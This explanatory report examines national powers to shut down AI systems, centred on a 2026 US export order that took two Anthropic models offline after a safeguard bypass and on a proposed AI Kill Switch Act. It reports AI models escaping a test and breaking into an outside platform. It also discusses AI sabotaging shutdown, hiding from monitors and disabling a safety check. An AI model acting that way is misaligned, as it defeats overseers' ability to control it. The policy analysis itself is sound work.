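# National powers to shut down AI systems and the coordination problems they create

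## What disconnecting an AI service involves, and which governments can do it

A shutdown order is a government's binding instruction to stop, restrict or withdraw an AI system or service. Some governments already have the power to issue one, and others are seeking it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), by the law professor Oren Perez, describes how the United States ordered the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The effect of such an order depends on where the parts of the service are, because each government can compel only the people and equipment within its reach. The company, the computers that run its model and its users are often in different countries.

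### One request, three countries

Suppose a student in Brazil asks a chatbot on her phone to explain a tax form, and the American company that makes the chatbot serves its South American customers from a data center in Chile. The phone sends her question through a Brazilian internet provider and international cables to Chile. Processors there combine her words with the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and compute an answer piece by piece. Running a trained model this way is called inference. The answer travels back to Brazil, and the whole process takes seconds.

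In this example, Brazil is the market state, where the system's users are. Chile is the host state, where the data center is. The United States is the home state, whose law governs the company that makes or runs the system.

Brazil controls the networks on its own soil, so it can order internet providers to block the chatbot's addresses and app stores to stop offering the app to Brazilians. It can also fine the company if the company has money or staff in the country. China wrote this kind of power into its 2023 rules on generative AI. Under those rules, Perez notes, the state internet regulator tells the relevant bodies to take technical and other measures against a service from outside the mainland. But a block leaves the model running in Chile for everyone else, and a determined Brazilian can often get around it by routing her connection through a third country.

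Chile can send officials to a data center in its territory and order the operator to disconnect the machines, or it can have the power cut. Every customer whose requests go to that data center then loses the service, including people in Brazil who have no say in Chilean law. The interruption may be short, since the AI company can redirect the traffic to a data center in another country if it has spare capacity and a copy of the model's weights there.

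The United States, as the home state, can directly order the company to disconnect the service, because the company's engineers hold the model weights and the administrator accounts for every data center it uses. It is the only one of the three states that can cut off all users at once with a single order. This power is weaker if someone outside the company has a copy of the model.

One country can occupy all three positions. When an American uses an American chatbot that runs in Virginia, the United States needs no other country's cooperation to shut it down. A country that is only a market state can deny its own residents a service, but it has no direct way to switch off a system abroad that is doing damage inside its borders.

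### Six places to halt a running system

A chatbot that only returns text is easy to disconnect. An agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, has more parts, which often belong to different companies. Perez distinguishes the model from the program that runs it. To send an email, the model produces a request, and the program, which holds the password to the email account, sends the message. The program and the model ordinarily run on servers operated by different firms.

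Perez identifies at least six places where someone can halt such a system. In the table, the deployer is the business or person that puts the agent to work.

| Halting point | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| The model, which stops producing output | The model's provider | Instructions that the model has already issued may still take effect |
| The links to tools and services | The deployer | The program may retry, choose another tool or find another route |
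| The server running the agent program | The deployer or a cloud company | The model still answers its other users, and the program can start again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The program carries on, with its requests to tools already sent |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips already in use, because export controls govern who may acquire them and not how they operate |
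| The power supply | The electric utility or the data center | Everything the agent has set going on other machines |

Suppose the student had asked an agent to book her a trip, and the provider stopped the model just after the agent had paid for the flight. A halt at any of the six points would not reverse the payment, any messages the agent had sent or any records it had changed. A power cut may also destroy the logs that investigators need to work out what the agent did.

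Perez's six points do not exactly match the three positions of a state. A home state can act on the model and its servers by giving orders to the provider. A host state can act directly on machines and electricity, but an agent can have two host states, one where the model runs and another where the program runs. A market state blocks the connection between the user and the service, which is not one of the six points. This may have little effect on an agent that already has its instructions and is carrying them out abroad.

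Existing law covers these places unevenly. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of those in force covers the servers on which a deployment runs, the processors or the power supply, and none provides for a halt at several points at once. (Engineers have proposed processors that stop working unless someone renews a license, which would add a control at the fifth point.)

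Someone may also have the technical means to stop an AI system but lack the legal authority, or the reverse. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm. In about 80 percent of the 1,213 cases he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the cases involving deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring were mostly ones in which someone could have intervened but nobody had clear legal authority to do so. For physical harms and for agents, the technical means were mostly missing. These figures are rough because they depend on machine reading of incident reports and on judgments about whether a stop that never happened could have worked. The division still suggests that a new legal power would help with some harms and do little about others until someone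 also builds the means to carry it out.

### Why downloaded weights escape

In the cases so far, only the provider has had copies of the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and, with enough computing power, run it. If the Brazilian student runs such a model on her computer at home, her question stays on that computer, so Brazil has no connection to block. The United States can order the maker to take down its download page and its own hosted version, but the maker cannot recall her copy.

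The halting points still exist for that copy, but the student now controls most of them. A government would have to find and act against each person who holds a copy, and it could do so only on its own territory. Large models are somewhat easier to stop. The most capable ones run on large numbers of specialized processors that few households own, so many users of a big open-weight model rent machines in a data center, where the host state can act.

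In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research organization, say they want governments to have the means for a coordinated halt. They regard computing power as the main place to intervene. Authorities would track where the chips go, inspect data centers, and monitor the chips or shut them off. They argue that if a dangerous model already exists, controls on training matter less and governments have to restrict inference.

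The three researchers are much less hopeful about weights that have already spread. They think preventing the use of a powerful model then becomes very hard, and that a government does better to act earlier by keeping the weights secure, limiting their release or preventing the training altogether. They see no technological obstacle to limiting releases, only a political one. Two measures could still work after a leak, but both get their lowest grade for technological readiness, which they give to ideas without a working prototype. One is a model that runs only on particular hardware, and the other is monitoring or restricting consumer computers, which would also be far more intrusive than inspecting data centers. The grades are preliminary estimates, but none of the measures they list is a ready way to recall a model from the public.

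### Kill switches and circuit breakers

"Kill switch" is the popular name for any technical control or legal power that shuts a system down at once. Perez objects to the phrase because it suggests one button and one decisive act. That description suits an escalator, where anyone can see the danger and press the button, and where stopping is generally safe. It doesn't suit a chemical plant, which operators have to shut down in a set order because an abrupt halt can cause the chemical release they are trying to prevent. It suits an AI agent even less, because no single company can stop all of it. The phrase also doesn't specify who may press the button or when the machine may restart.

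A circuit breaker is a temporary halt with triggers and restart rules set in advance. The best-known example is on the US stock exchanges, which compare the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with its previous close. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), a fall of 7 or 13 percent between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. stops trading for at least 15 minutes, though each level can trigger only one halt a day. A fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day. After the shorter halts, auctions set the prices at which stocks reopen.

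Regulators arrived at these numbers after several attempts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the exchanges, approved the first version in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, according to its *Order Granting Accelerated Approval of a Proposed Rule Change* (2022). The triggers were then a fixed number of points on the Dow Jones index. They first halted trading in October 1997, after a fall of only 4.5 percent, and prices dropped again after the pause and set off a second halt. The SEC then switched to percentages and put the lowest trigger at 10 percent. The market fell 9 percent in the "flash crash" of May 2010, which was not enough to trigger a halt. The present thresholds date from 2012.

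Exchanges used these trading halts on four days in March 2020. Each time, they promptly halted more than 9,000 securities, all of which were trading again within 30 minutes of the end of the pause. About 5,000 options trades were executed after the halts had begun, and the exchanges had to cancel them. The SEC concluded that the mechanism had worked as designed and had done no apparent harm, but it found the evidence "not conclusive" on whether the pauses had calmed the market. For those who recommend the same device for AI, this record shows that a prearranged halt can work smoothly but provides much less evidence about whether it helps.

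The exchanges recently had to rewrite one of their restart rules. After a 20 percent fall, trading used to stop "for the remainder of the trading day", which in practice meant until 4:00 a.m. the next trading day, because no exchange opened earlier. Several exchanges now plan to add overnight sessions from 9:00 p.m., starting on December 6, 2026. Under the old wording, they would have reopened on the same evening as the halt. The exchange MIAX Pearl (2026) explains in its filing that the industry agreed to keep 4:00 a.m. as the earliest restart for all exchanges, because an earlier one would take away some of the time investors need to assess what had happened, and large institutions might not yet be trading at night. The SEC (2026) lists matching rule changes from three other exchanges, IEX, LTSE and MX2.

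An AI circuit breaker would lack much of what makes the stock exchanges' arrangement work. The exchanges have a single public number to watch, one national regulator and a shared set of rules, and they still had to negotiate to keep some of their members from reopening early. AI companies in different countries have no shared measure of danger and no common regulator. If one country halted its companies' models for a week, companies elsewhere could keep running theirs.

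### Five questions for any shutdown power

Perez examines four aspects of powers to stop a machine: what can technically be stopped, who has the authority to stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. For governments acting across borders, it helps to consider review and restart separately, which gives five questions.

1. Who may order the stop? The answer may be a minister, a regulator or a court, in a home, host or market state. Whoever gives the order often controls none of the six halting points and depends on a company to carry it out.
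2. On what evidence? Anyone can check a stock index. Perez finds that AI laws often leave the regulated company to decide whether the threshold for a stop has been crossed, and a capable system may be able to corrupt the evidence the company relies on.
3. What exactly does the order cut, and for whom? It may cover one account, one model or a whole data center, and it may affect a country's residents, foreigners only, or every user in the world.
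4. Who reviews the order? Review can come before a stop, through a judge's approval, or after it, through an appeal or an inquiry. The US exchanges, for instance, must send the SEC an analysis within six months of any market-wide halt.
5. How does it end? Restart conditions are the rules on when a stopped system may run again and who decides. None of the forty instruments in Perez's survey gives a complete account of them, so a company under a shutdown order may have no way of knowing what it must do to get the order lifted.

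## The United States order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released its most capable model to date in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations that use it to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Claude Fable 5 went on sale to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both versions, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

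### From release to return

A week before the release, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary scheme that invites the makers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to show them to the government up to 30 days before release. The White House had planned a 90-day window but shortened it after industry leaders objected, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. Under section 3(c), which Perez quotes, nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. This is narrower than a ban on such requirements, which is how R Street reads the clause. The order creates no power to block a model, but it leaves powers under other laws unchanged, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

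Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times published its story as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic "must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before exporting the models to any destination or to any foreign person, wherever located. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

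The order allowed Anthropic to serve foreigners only with a license. Anthropic had none, and the order took effect immediately. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said that it believed the order was a misunderstanding but would comply, which meant disabling both models for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this was because the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Opening an account takes little more than an email address, R Street notes, and an internet address shows at best where a user is. A French engineer in San Francisco on a work visa looks like any other local customer. By midnight both models were off worldwide, while Anthropic's other models kept running. LBC reported that Amazon's cloud division, which also sells access to Claude, said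 Anthropic had asked it to cut off "all users in all regions".

The two models came back in stages. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15. In a June 26 letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline. By then Anthropic had been working with officials on a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, 19 days after its withdrawal. Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to widen access to Mythos 5.

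The government also intervened in the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, though less severely. At the government's request, OpenAI held back the general release and at first offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Perez finds no order behind the request, only voluntary testing agreements dating back to 2024. OpenAI complied under protest and released the model to the public in early July.

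### How an export rule came to cover a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license to export certain civilian goods, software or technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Ordinarily an exporter checks a public list to see whether its product needs a license and for which countries. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have added model weights to that list. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, so an order based on the list was unlikely.

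BIS can also act without the list by writing privately to a single company to say that a certain kind of transaction now needs a license. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect immediately, without public notice or a comment period. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to American companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Those letters concern particular customers in China and often precede a public rule.

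Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license where there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm acknowledges that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis, but it calls it unprecedented to use these grounds for a license requirement that covers every foreign person, whatever the country or use.

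The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If an engineer in California gives controlled technology or source code to a colleague who is an Indian citizen, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule counts students and workers on visas as foreign, but not permanent residents. Anthropic therefore had to lock out some of its own employees.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

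All of this assumes that Anthropic exports something when a foreigner uses its model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers separately whether the weights, the outputs or access to the running model could count as the export. He finds the order at least plausible on its face.

Export law applies most naturally to the model's weights, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights. The student in Brazil who asked about a tax form, for example, received only an answer. A control on the weights would affect the foreign employees at Anthropic who work with them, but hardly any users. Rozenshtein adds that such a control might exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

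Whether a model's outputs count as exports is a harder question. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, which can include equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Mythos 5 wrote working attack instructions for someone abroad, that text might well count as an export, but a tax explanation would not. To justify cutting off all use on this theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

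When Rozenshtein wrote on June 15, he could only infer the order's legal basis. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter the next day, and it gave little support to the theory about outputs. As the Harvard Law Review essay points out, Lutnick restricted the two models by name. He did not refer to individual outputs or identify any controlled item that they would help someone build.

The remaining issue is access, where the legal objections are strongest. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access is not a release because it reveals nothing. Fable 5's users do not see its weights or source code. BIS also advised in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown found that these opinions were still on the agency's website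 after the June order.

Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. They can do this through distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing older software. Programmers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from its machine-readable version, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes that version. If selling a program doesn't count as a release even though buyers could reconstruct its source code, the possibility of distillation is a weak reason to count a chat as one.

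Members of Congress had noticed this gap in export control law before the order. Plural Policy, a legislation tracker, reports that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, and that the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee the next day. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler of New York, told the House that under existing law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record (2026). Gabe Amo of Rhode Island, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said only that the law did not "explicitly" cover remote access. If the Commerce Department could already control remote access, the bill was largely unnecessary. The vote is evidence of what legislators believed, but it doesn't bind a court, and the debate was mainly about Chinese companies renting American chips through the cloud.

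One supporter told the House that the bill concerned users from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but its text covers any foreign person who reaches a controlled item over a network, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. If the bill had been law in June and the models had counted as controlled items, Lutnick would have had a much stronger legal basis for cutting off users in allied countries too. In November 2026, without waiting for the Senate, Commerce restricted China's remote use of advanced computing power (Kurland, 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). That kind of remote access involves renting processors rather than querying a model.

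Sanctions law was another possible route, since the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the statute behind those sanctions exempts "informational materials", which may include a chatbot's answers. Rozenshtein's "plausible" is therefore well supported for the weights but much less so for ordinary use, which is what the order stopped.

### Two accounts of the bypass

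David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, publicly gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. He said it unlocked the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort after the company refused.

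Anthropic disputes nearly all of this. In its June 12 statement, it said the technique was narrow and essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws it had seen were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence. According to CEPA (2026), a policy institute that works on relations between the United States and Europe, the company also says that officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details and never genuinely asked for its cooperation.

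By June 30 Anthropic had studied Amazon's report and found in tests that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. The company also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact it had left out of its first statement. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had also shown the research to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who concluded that "the Fable 5 export controls harm US cybersecurity".

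Anthropic ran these tests itself and chose the expert, so neither is independent. The government has offered less evidence. At a House hearing in July, members questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about a report that a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. Anthropic says researchers from the center examined its old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

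The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* infers that officials wanted the model offline for Americans as well and knew the order would have that effect. Officials also reportedly feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this report had a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it.

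Hoefer, a lobbyist who specializes in AI, argues that Anthropic and the government could accept the same facts and still disagree about which models to control. In its defense, Anthropic assumes that a model is worth controlling only if it adds to what an adversary can already do. A government may instead decide to control any model with a sensitive ability, because nobody can take the ability back once it has spread, and proof that it is new may come too late. Under that approach, Anthropic's comparisons with other models are irrelevant, but the government would also have to control those other models, and Commerce imposed no controls on GPT-5.5.

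### The Pentagon dispute and the charge of retaliation

The order came while Anthropic was fighting the administration in court. The company's contracts prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. On March 3 he formally determined that Claude presented a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to the chronology in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). No American company had received the supply chain risk label before. Anthropic sued, alleging that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety.

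Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so two courts took up the dispute, and they disagreed. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. She noted that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after labeling it a danger. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as saying this was not "consistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), and accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

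The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

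Neither ruling was about the export order. The evidence that the order was further retaliation is its timing, the lack of similar controls on comparable models, and Hegseth's reaction. He wrote of throwing Anthropic out of the Pentagon that "every passing day proves why that was the right move." Against this, a different department issued the order, the complaint came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and the government lifted the controls in under three weeks. The government also pressed OpenAI to hold back a model, though only by request. Hostility may have made officials quicker to choose the harshest measure, but the public evidence does not show that it was the reason they acted.

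### What users, defenders and allies lost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure presumably counts everyone who could have used it, since the model had been on sale for only three days. Individual users could switch to an older Claude model or to a rival's. Businesses had more work to do, because some had built Fable 5 into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guidance, advised such companies to look for tools that switch automatically to the newest model and for overseas staff who reach a model through a sales or coding system. One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The government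 lifted the controls a week later.

The figures for cyber defenders come from Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says that Mozilla's team fixed 271 bugs the model had found in a single release of the Firefox browser. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97 of them. These numbers suggest what defenders stood to lose, but nobody has counted the flaws that went unrepaired during the outage. They also show that patching was limited by a shortage of people to do it, which a stronger model would only partly relieve.

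More than 80 security leaders signed a letter calling the shutdown reckless because it took tools from defenders while attackers could find similar ones elsewhere. Some evidence supports the claim that similar tools were available. In a simulated cyberattack by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. Chinese companies also released strong models with downloadable weights in the week of the order. Krikorian concedes that none of this proves other models had caught up with Mythos.

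Allied governments lost access along with everyone else. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* says many of them were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. There are no public figures on how many did so or how much the interruption harmed them. The organizations that regained Mythos 5 on June 26 were all in the United States, so allied governments had to wait longer. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country relying on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight", and European politicians have since pressed for alternatives.

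A week before the order, the administration had issued a national security memorandum directing US agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system their missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The June order put allied governments in the position that the memorandum is meant to keep the United States out of.

### The five questions

1. Who ordered the stop? The Secretary of Commerce did, acting for the home state. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licenses, but Kessler told the House that "is informed" letters do not need their approval. The government switched nothing off itself. It relied on Anthropic, which in turn needed Amazon to close access through its cloud.

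2. On what evidence? The legal test was an "unacceptable risk" of military intelligence use, and no published standard states what a model must do to meet it. On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and whether he had judged all models alike, in the letter Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first, if Anthropic's tests are right. A shared scale would help, but Anthropic is drafting this one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and governments would need to check it before relying on it.

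3. What did the order cut, and for whom? It covered two models and named only foreigners, but it cut off every user in the world. It would have been leaky even if Anthropic had been able to sort its customers, since nothing in it stopped an American from forwarding the model's answers to someone abroad, as R Street points out.

4. Who reviewed it? No judge or outside body did so beforehand. Afterward came the customer's lawsuit, the letter from the four House members and the July hearing. Anthropic complied and negotiated. It says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in statute, and members of Congress have since proposed bills to create one.

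5. How did it end? Lutnick's first letter contained procedures for a license application but no conditions for lifting the requirement. The House members had to ask what the criteria were and who would decide. The terms emerged from the talks: the new classifier, and promises of early access for government testers, faster reports of jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The reopening was also reversible. On June 26 Lutnick reserved the right to change the license requirements and to alter the list of approved organizations "at any time". At the July hearing, Kessler warned that his agency has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that stay outside the voluntary scheme.

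## The AI Kill Switch Act and rival American bills

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used a law that Congress wrote for exports to take Anthropic's models offline. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's objection that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would supply part of that framework. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep working controls for stopping their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use those controls.

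Anthropic has since circulated a draft that would leave the shutdown decision to a federal court, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wants his state to have a shutdown power. None of these proposals had become law by late November 2026.

### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The bill applies to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers companies that run such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar channel and, together with their affiliates, took in at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

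The bill would therefore not cover a start-up in its first year of sales, however capable its model. It could cover a cloud company that resells another firm's model, because the definition includes companies that run a system incorporating the model. Homeland Security would have to revise both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterward, taking into account the burden on small businesses, national security and how companies distribute their model weights.

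Lieu told CNBC that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called them "a difficult problem" because people can change a model however they like after downloading it. But the bill does not exempt them, and a large company that sold hosted access to an open-weight model would seem to meet the definition.

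Each company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop inference
- end users' access to the system
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk
- shut the system down

The bill does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. The difference matters for agents, because an order to the AI company would not cover a program running on another firm's server.

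According to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*, Homeland Security would write the detailed requirements through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The agency would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. It would also have to consider requiring controls milder than a shutdown, such as slowing a model down, limiting its computing power, disabling one of its abilities or moving a dependent operation to an earlier version. Lieu's August 2026 op-ed, *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, describes this as a rule to "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do." The bill's text is looser, because it requires an order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident but does not require the Secretary to try a milder measure first.

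### What counts as a covered incident

The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

1. Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
2. Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
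3. Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples are disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing rules or safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

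None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions, but it does not define "other structured testing".

The bill requires deaths or economic damage only for incidents of unintended conduct. The other kinds of incident have no minimum harm, so they can cover minor events. Suppose a coding agent switches off a safety check that keeps blocking its work, and the programmer notices and switches it back on. The agent has changed a safety restriction without permission, so on a literal reading the Secretary could issue an order. The proportionality requirement should rule out a shutdown in this case, but the Secretary decides what is proportionate.

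### Running the two incidents of 2026 through the text

The sponsors introduced the bill after the June order and after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rep. Ted Lieu's office said in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents". The bill's text does not support this claim for the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, and the claim is seriously doubtful for the escape.

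When Amazon's researchers got around those safeguards, nobody had told the model to shut down, it had concealed nothing, and there were no reports of deaths or damage. The government could argue that the model had pursued a goal its developer did not intend, but it was doing what its users asked, and those users were researchers probing it for weaknesses, which is close to the bill's definition of red-teaming. Officials were also worried about what foreign hackers might do later, while the bill requires an incident that has already happened. The Secretary could probably have acted once criminals had used the same bypass to cause $100 million in damage.

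Some of the bill's supporters describe it as preventive. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said in the sponsors' announcement that it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses the words "credible risk" only in the passage on the controls companies must build, not in the passage on orders.

The escape from OpenAI's test looks much more like a loss of control, but the bill's exclusion for testing may cover it. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the power, and TechRepublic says it may not. One could argue that the exclusion does not apply, because red-teaming has to take place in a controlled environment and the models had left theirs when they reached Hugging Face's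 servers. But OpenAI could reply that the whole episode was "other structured testing", and the bill gives a court little help in deciding.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not released one of the models. This raises a further difficulty, because the bill defines covered systems only by the cost of computing but defines covered companies by the systems they offer to others. It is unclear whether an order could reach a model that a company uses only internally, as it usually does with its newest and least understood models.

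It makes sense to exempt testing because companies test AI systems for concealment and disobedience in order to correct these behaviors, and they would look less hard if every discovery could lead to a government order. An exemption limited to tests in which the system stays inside the test environment would protect this work without covering escapes.

The power would apply most clearly to a system already in commercial use. If an electricity company's AI agent did not stop when instructed, the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt. The bill does not limit export controls, so the Commerce Department could respond to another jailbreak as it did in June.

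### From the order to the appeal

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must then comply and, "as soon as practicable", preserve the model weights and operating records, notify users as far as it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. Preserving the weights makes a restart possible, and the records would help investigators work out what went wrong. Homeland Security must verify the shutdown, for example by inspection, and report to Congress on the incident and its reasons for acting. The bill sets no deadline for that report.

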